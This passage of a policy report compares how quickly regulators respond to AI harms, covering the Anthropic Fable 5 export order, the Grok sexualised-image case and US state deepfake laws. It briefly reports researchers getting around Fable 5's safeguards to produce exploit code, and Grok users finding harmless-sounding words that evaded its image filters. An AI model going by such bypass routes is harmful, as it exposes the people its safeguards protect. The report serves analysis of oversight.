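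The ruling came 16 days after the primary, too late to contain the calls that prompted it but useful in denying later callers an excuse. The FCC's $6 million fine on Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, relied on a separate law against falsified caller identification and became final only in September 2024. The 1991 law did not clearly require callers to disclose their use of AI, so the FCC had to begin ordinary rulemaking to impose that requirement. The ruling also carries less legal weight since the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law.

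The US government's order against Anthropic was faster and had far wider effects. On 9 June 2026 the company released its most capable model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to selected security partners as Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received a letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

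The Commerce Department had sent what officials call an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Applying either provision to people who use a model over the internet was new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that remote use of software is not an export, and a bill to extend its authority to remote access was still before Congress.

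Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House official, said that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the technique narrow and the flaws minor. It later tested weaker models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many of them could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

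On 26 June the department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests, so the order still affected users after it ended. The published evidence points to a false alarm, although most of it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. A customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, but the government withdrew it before any court ruled. An emergency order can therefore have its full effect, good and bad, before a judge considers it.

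### Errors in both directions

The American response to COVID-19 in February 2020 shows how one faulty part can disable a central system. On 4 February the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a test designed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the CDC sent kits to state laboratories. Many of them found that one component gave false signals on samples without the virus. Hospital laboratories normally develop some of their own tests without FDA approval, but under the emergency declaration they needed its authorisation for a coronavirus test. Most samples had to go to the CDC in Atlanta until late February. On 29 February the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to use their own tests while it reviewed them.

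The delay from authorisation to that change was 25 days. A harm that doubles every four days, as in the earlier example, would grow about 76-fold in that time. South Korea's regulator also authorised its first commercial test on 4 February, but it had asked several companies to develop tests, and by the end of the month the country was testing more than 10,000 people a day. Both countries had a central regulator, but South Korea's used its authority to admit several suppliers, while the American system relied on one. Producing a working test is a best-shot task, so extra suppliers made it less likely that a country would have no working test.

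The FDA then made the opposite mistake with antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. In March 2020 it let companies sell them without prior review. Many inaccurate tests reached the market, and in May the FDA required companies to apply for authorisation. An AI regulator would risk repeating the CDC's failure if it relied on one official method of testing models, and the FDA's if it accepted any evaluator's certificate.

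*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, is the clearest quantitative study of errors in ordinary drug approvals. A regulator can approve a drug that does not work (a miss, in this report's terms) or reject one that does (a false alarm). The usual statistical threshold for a trial gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. A stricter threshold reduces that chance but makes effective drugs fail more often, unless the trial enrols more patients.

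Isakov and colleagues used data on death and disability to estimate the harm from each kind of mistake, then calculated the threshold with the lowest expected harm for 25 deadly diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times looser than the standard one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the standard threshold was too cautious for one disease and too lenient for the other. These figures depend on how the study weighs side effects against untreated illness, and a looser threshold might encourage companies to test less promising drugs. They also concern decisions before a product's release, when the regulator has trial data that nobody has for a new AI harm. Even so, a central regulator should vary its standard of proof with the harm each mistake would cause,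 as Sah recommends for committees.

Central agencies can also act for bad reasons. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the label "unlawful retaliation". The label was separate from the export controls, and the ruling does not decide whether those were justified. It shows that a court may take months to correct an agency whose authority a company cannot avoid.

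### Private regulators as an alternative

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI, because developers update their models almost weekly and legal thresholds based on a model's size soon go out of date. Ball proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met the required standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their users cause. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

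Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets", in which government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and requires companies to buy oversight from a private regulator that the government licenses and audits. A private regulator of banks might build software that continuously samples their transactions and tests their AI systems. It could hold licences in many countries, so it would not have to wait for them to agree on one rule. Clark works at Anthropic, a company that such a market would regulate.

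Continuous monitoring could speed up detection and judgment, the steps where government agencies usually lack data and engineers. A private body could also change a technical test without the years of work OSHA needs. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) make a similar case for voluntary technical standards, arguing that people close to the technology can respond faster than legislators. They concede that such standards are not binding and that industry may capture the bodies that write them.

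Capture is a serious problem when companies choose and pay those who check them. Credit rating agencies worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis, and 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded, according to the US commission that investigated the crisis. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits of results. Audits can work for fraud, which happens often enough to measure. They would reveal much less about the risk of a rare disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, because a lax private regulator could have a perfect record until one happened.

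Ball's voluntary scheme also leaves out any developer that declines to join, and a reckless developer has the least reason to submit to inspection. Developers outside the scheme could still be sued, but lawsuits rarely stop a harm within days. Withdrawing a certificate or a licence puts pressure on a company but doesn't force it to switch anything off unless the law requires that. Both proposals also need legislation. They would speed up later changes to technical requirements but do little about a harm that arrives before the scheme exists.

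Government regulators are also open to capture and political pressure, as the Pentagon case illustrates, so this objection does not decisively favour either side. Private inspectors seem most useful for finding problems and judging their technical severity, while a public authority keeps the power to compel action. Nobody has tested either proposal on AI, and the claim that private regulators would respond faster is still a prediction.

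### What makes a regulator fast

| Action | Clock starts | Takes effect | Time | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic | Models' release, 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 3 days | Existing statute of 2018, read in a new way |
| Garante's order on ChatGPT | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 10 days | GDPR, which had applied since 2018 |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | Calls, 21 January 2024 | 8 February 2024 | 18 days | Existing statute of 1991 |
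| Average OSHA standard | OSHA's first public notice | Final standard | 7 years 9 months | Existing power, but a new rule |
| First high-risk duties of the EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | Over 6 years 7 months | New law |

In each of the fast cases, the regulator already had a power it could plausibly apply, and it either issued an order to one company or interpreted an existing statute. The British and EU regulators that opened cases over Grok's images in January 2026 also used existing laws. OSHA's record shows that a general authority to make rules is not enough for a fast response, because the agency must still complete every step for each new rule.

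The comparison is biased because it includes only regulators that chose to act. Data protection authorities in every other EU country had the same GDPR power in March 2023, but none blocked ChatGPT. An existing power makes a quick response possible, but officials must be willing to use it. Responses may also be quicker when few people have to agree. Each of the two quickest orders was signed by a single official, while the FCC needed a vote of five commissioners. Three cases are too few to separate this from other causes.

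All three regulators relied on outside evidence. OpenAI disclosed the leak itself, voters reported the calls, and Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5. Reporting duties could get such information to regulators more reliably.

Extending an existing power to AI is quick, but it gives companies no standard to meet in advance. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in law, and Rozenshtein thinks Congress should create a framework with clear standards. Instead, the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" in early August 2026 and kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Legislators could create an emergency power before the next incident, with a published threshold for using it and a time limit like the six months for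 OSHA's emergency standards or the 30 days for the Garante president's order. The Garante's version seems better suited to AI because it lets one person act within hours but requires others to confirm the decision while it can still be undone.

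## Many national regulators at once: the Grok image case of 2026

In January 2026, authorities on five continents had to decide how to respond to the same images from the same company. The Grok case is the closest thing to a natural comparison of national responses, because the harm and the press coverage were much the same everywhere. However, the authorities watched one another, and a change X made for one country could protect people in all of them. The case is therefore better evidence of how fast each authority acted than of how much its actions helped.

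### How the images spread

In March 2025 xAI let users request images from @Grok, the chatbot's public account on X, and about a month later it let them request edits to existing pictures. In May the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would publicly edit pictures of women to undress them, in an article cited by *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the tools behind fake intimate images. Such images became far more numerous after xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's, on 23 and 24 December. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports that users then found harmless-sounding words, such as "floss", that got past the filters. PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. Anything @Grok made in a public thread was public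 by default, so creating an image also published it.

The Canadian office cites press estimates of more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, each day of delay added about 144,000 images. The office also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that more than 23,000 of the images showed children, but takes no position on the exact volume.

Regulators got no warning from the companies' own risk assessments. xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok.

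### The sequence of events

Day 0 in the table is 28 December 2025, when X and xAI say they became aware of the images. Most of the dates for governments come from *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) and a Reuters round-up republished in the Cyprus Mail. The dates for the companies' own steps are the ones they gave the Canadian office. Ofcom is the UK's communications regulator.

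| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | 0 | X and xAI start their crisis protocol |
| 2 January 2026 | 5 | Reuters reports the flood; Paris prosecutors confirm an investigation; India gives X 72 hours to report what it is doing |
| 5 January | 8 | Ofcom demands an explanation from X, due on 9 January |
| 7 January | 10 | Australia's online safety regulator says it is investigating |
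| 8 January | 11 | The European Commission orders X to keep its Grok documents until the end of 2026; xAI limits image generation through @Grok to paying users and blocks requests there for sexualised deepfakes |
| 10 January | 13 | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | 14 | Malaysia restricts access to Grok |
| 12 January | 15 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | 17 | California's attorney general opens an investigation; xAI extends its controls to every version of Grok |
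| 15 January | 18 | Canada's privacy commissioner opens complaints against X and xAI |
| 16 January | 19 | California's attorney general sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter |
| 20 January | 23 | Brazil gives xAI 30 days to stop the images |
| 21 January | 24 | The Philippines says it will restore access to Grok |
| 23 January | 26 | Malaysia says it has restored access |
| 26 January | 29 | The Commission opens a formal DSA case |
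| 3 February | 37 | Paris prosecutors search X's office; the UK's data protection regulator opens an investigation |
| 17 February | 51 | Ireland's data protection regulator opens an investigation |
| 26 March | 88 | An Amsterdam court orders X and xAI to stop |
| 11 June | 165 | Canada's commissioner publishes a finding against both companies |
| 14 October | 290 | Ofcom narrows its investigation to illegal content and complaints |
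| 23 November | 330 | Virginia and Oregon sue over the images |
| 2 December | 339 | An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools starts to apply |

Sources disagree by a day on two of these dates. Reuters dated India's notice to 2 January, and the Times of India reported it on 3 January. News outlets reported the limit to paying users on 9 January, but the companies say they imposed it on 8 January.

According to Ofcom's official case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional notice, which must come before a final decision. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) had reported that the investigation was already in a new phase, in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. By 3 December, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had decided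 its case or fined X over the images.

### What each authority could do

The next table counts days from 28 December. A binding step is one that X or xAI legally had to obey, or one that took effect without their cooperation.

| Authority | First demand or inquiry | First binding step | Final finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | 5 | 5 (direction to take content down) | None known |
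| Paris prosecutors | 5 | 37 (search of X's office) | None known |
| Ofcom | 8 | Within about 28 (information request) | None by day 339 |
| European Commission | 11 | 11 (order to keep documents) | None by day 340 |
| Indonesia's communications ministry | 13 | 13 (block) | None known |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | Before 14 | 14 (block) | None known |
| California's attorney general | 17 | None known | None known |
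| Canada's privacy commissioner | 18 | None; the office cannot compel | 165 |
| Amsterdam District Court | Not applicable | 88 (injunction) | Preliminary ruling only |

Some of the quickest binding steps changed nothing for victims because they only preserved evidence, as the Commission's order did, or obtained it, as Ofcom's requests did. Indonesia's block on day 13 was the first government measure known to have stopped people from using the tool, and xAI had already limited the tool by then.

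Indonesia and Malaysia could act quickly because their authorities can cut off a service before establishing that it broke the law. Malaysia's regulator called its restriction preventive and said it would last until X and xAI had effective safeguards. In the UK only a court can order a block, and Ofcom (2026) said in February that the law sets a high bar because blocking affects freedom of expression. Ofcom must also hear the company's response to any provisional decision. It can eventually impose a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so X had reason to take even a slow investigation seriously.

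UK law allows a court to make an interim order before Ofcom finishes an investigation. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee from the person who runs online safety at Ofcom, explains why this is of little use when speed matters. Ofcom must show that a breach is likely, which in practice takes nearly as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths suggests lowering the threshold and giving Ofcom itself a new power, subject to limits and safeguards, to require temporary action in urgent cases. This power would resemble the one that let the Garante's president act alone against ChatGPT.

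The scope of each law mattered as much as its speed. Britain's Online Safety Act covers material that users share with one another, including images that @Grok posts on X. It does not generally cover images that a chatbot makes for one person in private, so Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. The UK's data protection regulator filled this gap. It could examine Grok both on X and in the app, because its job is to check whether companies use personal data lawfully. Canada's commissioner also covered every version of Grok.

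The EU's arrangement is more centralized. When the Commission opened its formal case, national regulators lost their power to enforce the DSA on the same suspected infringements, according to the press release that IT-Online reprinted. Ireland's media regulator had already said that it was working through the Commission. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the Commission had questioned X about Grok in September 2025 and fined it 120 million euros on other grounds that December. The Commission could impose interim measures if X failed to make meaningful changes. Vergnolle argues that the case will test the DSA on the most clearly illegal kind of content, and that a failure would weaken it against more contested harms such as disinformation.

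The EU's legislators added the ban on nudification tools to an amendment of the AI Act that they were already negotiating. The ban started to apply 339 days after the companies noticed the images, while the Commission was still working on a case under the existing law. A rule can therefore arrive within a year when legislators have a suitable bill at hand, but Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are a better answer than vigorous enforcement of old ones.

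The Commission's case did not stop others in Europe from acting. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch centre on online sexual abuse, had concluded that regulators were moving too slowly. It went to court with a victim support fund and obtained a binding order 59 days after the Commission opened its case. The order set a penalty of 100,000 euros a day, up to a total of 10 million according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still use it to make illegal images. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order in effect applies worldwide, because it forbids Grok to undress people who live in the Netherlands and Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. This is the winning side's reading, but if it is right, one national court can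 also protect people in other countries.

Canada was the first to issue a final finding but has the weakest power to enforce one. Its commissioner concluded that X and xAI had used people's images without valid consent, and recommended that they suspend the image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies called a suspension unwarranted but committed to annual outside audits and regular monitoring. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026) reports that the commissioner cannot compel compliance.

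In the United States, no federal regulator had responded officially by mid-January. California sent a cease-and-desist letter, which threatened legal action but was not an order. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon did not sue SpaceX, which had acquired xAI and X in February, until November. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, and Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Both cases are unresolved.

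### Why X changed course

X and xAI say they began to investigate on 28 December, before any regulator had acted. They started sweeping for offending content at once but did not introduce technical limits until more than ten days later, a delay the Canadian office called untimely. By then Reuters had reported the flood of images, French prosecutors had opened an investigation, and Ofcom had demanded an explanation. India was dissatisfied with X's first reply. The Commission issued its order to keep documents on the same day as the limits.

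Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks, Ofcom's formal investigation and California's inquiry all came after 8 January, so none of them caused that day's limits, although X may have feared such steps. Any of them could have contributed to the broader restriction of 14 January. So could a letter of 9 January in which three US senators asked Apple and Google to enforce their app stores' terms, since removal from the stores would have hurt X in every country at once. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* credits pressure from European regulators for the change. But X faced all these pressures within two weeks, and there is no public record of how its managers weighed them, so nobody can attribute the change to any one of them.

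The form of the restriction is better evidence that the law mattered. xAI said on 14 January that it would use people's location to block images of real people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", without naming the countries. Bad publicity alone would have given it little reason to distinguish between countries. Restricting images by country also reduced what one regulator could do for the rest of the world. xAI could have stopped new images for everyone at its own servers, a best-shot task, but its limit by country leaves people exposed wherever the law is weak.

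The authorities did not obviously wait for one another, although models of free riding predict that they would. At least eight took a public step in the first two weeks of January. But they relied heavily on the same press reports and outside estimates, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than the same number of independent findings would be. Ofcom later gathered its own evidence in February and March, when its researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts and devices. Digital Policy Alert lists this work as a behavioural audit.

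### Whether the images stopped

The research group AI Forensics sampled Grok's images before and after the first limits. Over half of the images sampled between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, compared with about 10 percent on 13 and 14 January. Most of the drop therefore came before xAI extended its controls to every version of Grok on 14 January. The limits of 8 January may have contributed, but users may also have lost interest, and the share does not measure how many images Grok still made.

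X's own figure is less favourable. In March it told the Canadian office that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The office objected that X had not said how many violations there were before the cut, and xAI supplied no figures for the separate Grok app. X also said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. If only 1% of the estimated three million sexualised images were of Canadians, that would be 30,000 images. Not all would have been illegal, and X removed others in its own sweeps, but user reports evidently dealt with only a small part of the problem.

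Later tests found that Grok could still make such images. IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non consensual nudes* (2026) reports that lawyers demonstrated this live in the Amsterdam court. A Reuters investigation, described by The News International, found that Grok produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, five months after the January restrictions, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on another investigation that found such material on Grok. These tests do not measure how often ordinary users succeed, so the evidence supports a large early reduction in such images, though the problem was not contained.

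### What the national blocks cost lawful users

The national blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia were blunt, cutting off people who used Grok to write text or answer questions along with those who used it to undress strangers in images. Malaysia's restriction lasted 12 days. No published study appears to measure what these users lost. The nearest evidence is the short-lived drop in Italian programmers' output during the 2023 block on ChatGPT. Losing Grok was probably less disruptive than losing ChatGPT had been, since users in 2026 could switch to several comparable chatbots, but this is an inference.

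X's own limits also affected lawful users, and in many more countries. People without a subscription could no longer generate images through @Grok, even harmless ones such as landscapes. By June xAI had closed the image section of the Grok app to non-paying users. Canada's proposed suspension would have gone further and stopped all image generation until the companies could prove that their safeguards worked.

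The blocks also failed to prevent much of the harm. They stopped people inside Indonesia or Malaysia from using Grok, but someone abroad could still make a fake image of a Malaysian woman and post it on X. A block could protect her from foreign users only indirectly, by pressing xAI to change the tool. The Philippines said it would restore access because Grok's developer had pledged to remove the image-manipulation tools, and Malaysia restored access after X added safeguards. Both conditions targeted the part of Grok that caused the harm. But X had announced its worldwide changes at least a week before either country restored access, so the blocks may have gained little that X had not already offered.

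## US states: statutes, attorneys general and federal preemption

In the Grok case, the American response came mainly from the states. A state can act against a new harm mainly through its legislature, which can pass a statute, or its attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, who can use an existing law.

### Passing a statute

A legislator introduces a bill, a committee hears witnesses and may amend it, and in every state but Nebraska two chambers must pass the same text. The governor then signs or vetoes it. The law may take effect at once or months later, and people it affects can ask a court to strike it down.

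Public Citizen's *Tracker* covers bills on election deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made recordings or images of things candidates never said or did. It gives both introduction and enactment dates for nine states that passed such laws in 2025 and 2026. The median time between the two dates was four months, with a range from two months in South Dakota and Tennessee to 14 in Vermont. By comparison, a major federal rule takes about two and a half years on average.

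The median covers only the bills that passed, and many states needed several attempts. Maryland's legislature let bills die in 2024 and 2025 before it passed one in 2026. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in June 2024, and the state enacted its law two years later. Connecticut's bills failed three years in a row. Many legislatures also meet for only part of the year, and Texas holds its regular session only in odd-numbered years. If a harm appears just after a session ends, legislators may not vote on a bill to address it for a year or more.

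### Enforcing a law that already exists

Every state has a consumer-protection law against deceptive business practices, which its attorney general can usually enforce without waiting for a new statute. The office learns of a problem from complaints or the press and demands documents from the company. It may then send a letter threatening legal action. If the company does not change the practice, the attorney general negotiates a settlement or sues, and can ask a judge to stop the practice before trial.

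State attorneys general can take early steps very quickly. California's sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days after opening an investigation. Binding steps are slower, and Virginia and Oregon sued about 11 months after Grok's images began to spread. An attorney general can also win changes without suing. When OpenAI restructured, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained commitments on safety and governance and then declined to object, according to an essay by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reprinted in Dhaka Courier. State agencies that issue permits can also act quickly by suspending them, as California did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

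Consumer-protection law works best against a company that has broken a promise. Virginia and Oregon can point to what xAI and X said about their safeguards, but a company that promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception. Oregon also claims that the safeguards themselves were inadequate, which will test how far existing law reaches. Companies often settle before a judge rules, so it is hard to tell how often attorneys general have been wrong. An attorney general's office can also change its priorities after an election. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to reassess their exposure in states with new attorneys general.

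Existing criminal law is no more reliable. After the fake Biden calls of January 2024, New Hampshire prosecutors charged Steve Kramer with 26 crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, as Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes* reports. A jury acquitted him in June 2025. The state's legislature enacted two election-deepfake laws in July and August 2024, about six months after the calls. That was before the November election, but the federal ruling on AI voices had taken only 18 days.

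### How deepfake laws spread

Nonconsensual sexual deepfakes date back to at least 2017, according to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*, a tracker by a firm that follows state legislation. In 2019 Virginia became the first state to cover them when it added them to its existing "revenge porn" law, and California followed the same year. Hawaii and Georgia acted in 2021. Illinois, Texas, New York, Minnesota and Louisiana did so in 2023, bringing the total to nine.

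In 2024, 22 states passed 29 laws on sexual deepfakes. That year, states passed 80 deepfake laws of all kinds, up from 15 in 2023, according to RightsTech's *Deepfake Laws Bring Prosecution and Penalties, but Also Pushback* (2025).

The table gives the number of states that had passed at least one law. The figures for sexual deepfakes up to 2023 are MultiState's. Later ones come from the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia: its *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025), its running page on the subject, and Ryan's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026). The early figures for elections are based on the dates in Public Citizen's tracker. The election column includes laws that later expired or were struck down in court.

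| Date | Sexual deepfakes | Election deepfakes | Federal law on sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 2 | 2 | None |
| End of 2021 | 4 | 2 | None |
| End of 2023 | 9 | 5 | None |
| January 2025 | 32 | 21 | None |
| July 2025 | 45 | 28 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May |
| January 2026 | 46 | 28 | Criminal penalties only |
| July 2026 | 48 | 33 | Platform duties in force since May |

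The trackers count slightly differently. Ballotpedia includes laws on AI-made child abuse images, while Pluribus News, using Public Citizen's narrower count, reported only 33 states with intimate-deepfake laws in spring 2025. All the counts show the same surge from 2024, and both parties contributed to it. Of the 174 deepfake laws that Ballotpedia counted up to July 2025, 80 came from states under full Republican control and 69 from states under full Democratic control.

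President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid notice. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, which began a year after the signing. By the day of the signing, 41 states had passed a total of 89 criminal laws on deepfakes, according to *Criminalizing Deepfakes* (Fichtner and Strader, 2026).

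Counting from 2017, the first states acted within about two years, most had acted after seven, Congress acted after eight, and the federal duty on platforms took effect after nine. Some states were slower than Congress. In October 2025, Public Citizen's *Tracker* of intimate-deepfake bills listed no law in Alaska, Missouri, New Mexico or Ohio, and laws protecting only minors in Mississippi and West Virginia. The federal act gave adults in those six states protection that their own legislatures had not.

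Congress has not gone further than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gives victims no right to sue (Rosen 2025). The DEFIANCE Act would create one, and the Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, at the height of the Grok controversy. It had not become law by August, when Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) also listed a bill against election deepfakes as introduced but not passed. Only the states have therefore passed laws on election deepfakes.

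The trackers count statutes but not prosecutions or images removed, so they don't measure how well the laws contain the harm. MultiState cites researchers who found 113,000 deepfakes uploaded to 35 sexual websites in the first nine months of 2023, 54 percent more than in all of 2022. When Grok produced an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days, 46 states already had laws on the subject. Most of those laws punish the person who makes or posts an image, whom police must first identify, so they do little to stop a tool that can make thousands of images an hour.

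### Laws that did not last

Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 - Present* reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes on 17 September 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election, and that Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, sued the same day. AB 2839 banned people from knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive election material, starting 120 days before a vote. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such material.

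Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 after 15 days, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" and stifles humour. He blocked it permanently in August 2025, ruling that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post and overrides inconsistent state law. Mendez also held that it barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video site Rumble. California appealed in September 2025.

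The first ruling means that courts will probably treat a broad state ban on false political content as overreach, because it covers satire as well as fraud. The second makes it hard for a state to stop harmful content by regulating the platforms that carry it. Congress can write exceptions to its own statutes, so in the TAKE IT DOWN Act it could impose a removal duty on platforms that states could not safely impose themselves.

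A federal court also struck down Hawaii's election law. Massachusetts enacted its law on 20 November 2024, two weeks after the general election, and included a clause repealing it on 1 February 2025, so it never applied to a general election. Courts have overturned laws in only two of the 33 states, but that figure probably understates the legal risk, since many of the other states' laws have not faced a final ruling. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as banning deceptive political deepfakes even when they carry a label. Maryland passed its law in May 2026, after Mendez's final ruling. A California district judge's ruling does not bind a court in Maryland, but challengers could raise the same objection there.

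In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on "high-risk" AI, which aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems. It was due to apply from February 2026, but lawmakers postponed it to June and then replaced the unpopular law with a lighter one, SB 189, before the original duties applied. By then, companies had spent two years preparing for them.

Differences between states' definitions cause less visible errors. In testimony to Vermont legislators, Kuckuk (2025) listed five terms that states use for much the same thing, including "synthetic media", "doctored media" and "materially deceptive media". Some states punish only people who meant to deceive, while others also punish those who should have known that the content was fake. Texas's ban covers the 30 days before an election, and Colorado's disclosure rule covers the 90 days before a general election. An unlabelled deepfake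 broadcast 45 days before a general election could therefore break only Colorado's law, while a correctly labelled one broadcast ten days before could break only Texas's.

The first state laws on sexual deepfakes varied widely. California's 2019 law and Illinois's 2023 law let victims sue but set no criminal penalty, while Tennessee made sharing such images a felony in 2025, with up to 15 years in prison. Victims' remedies still depend partly on where they live.

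### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable general models. These laws address catastrophic risks more than fake images, and their drafters borrowed from one another far more closely than those of the deepfake laws did.

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed heavy duties on AI developers. The state then passed a narrower law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), SB 53 requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

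New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but the governor signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's text. It applies from January 2027 to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition*. Illinois followed in 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

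In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) finds that the transparency provisions of the three laws are substantially identical. The table shows what each state changed and includes the federal draft bill of June 2026, which took some of its language almost word for word from California.

| Law | What it adds to California's model | Weakness that Bullock identifies |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The original transparency text | A developer can comply with a thin document, as xAI does |
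| New York, RAISE Act | Some power for the state's financial regulator to write detailed rules | A state financial agency may struggle to regulate software firms based in California |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Independent audits | Companies pay their own auditors, and no agency has explicit power to set detailed standards |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Licensed auditors and broad federal power to write rules | Unclear consequences when an auditor finds a developer's precautions inadequate |

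Each state kept the common text and added something the previous state's law lacked. This is close to what defenders of state lawmaking hope for, although it happened within about a year, too quickly for New York or Illinois to see results from California. The laws mainly require developers to publish, report and undergo audits, which helps a state notice a danger more than stop one.

### The fight over federal preemption

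Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. It can also bar states from legislating on a subject without replacing their laws.

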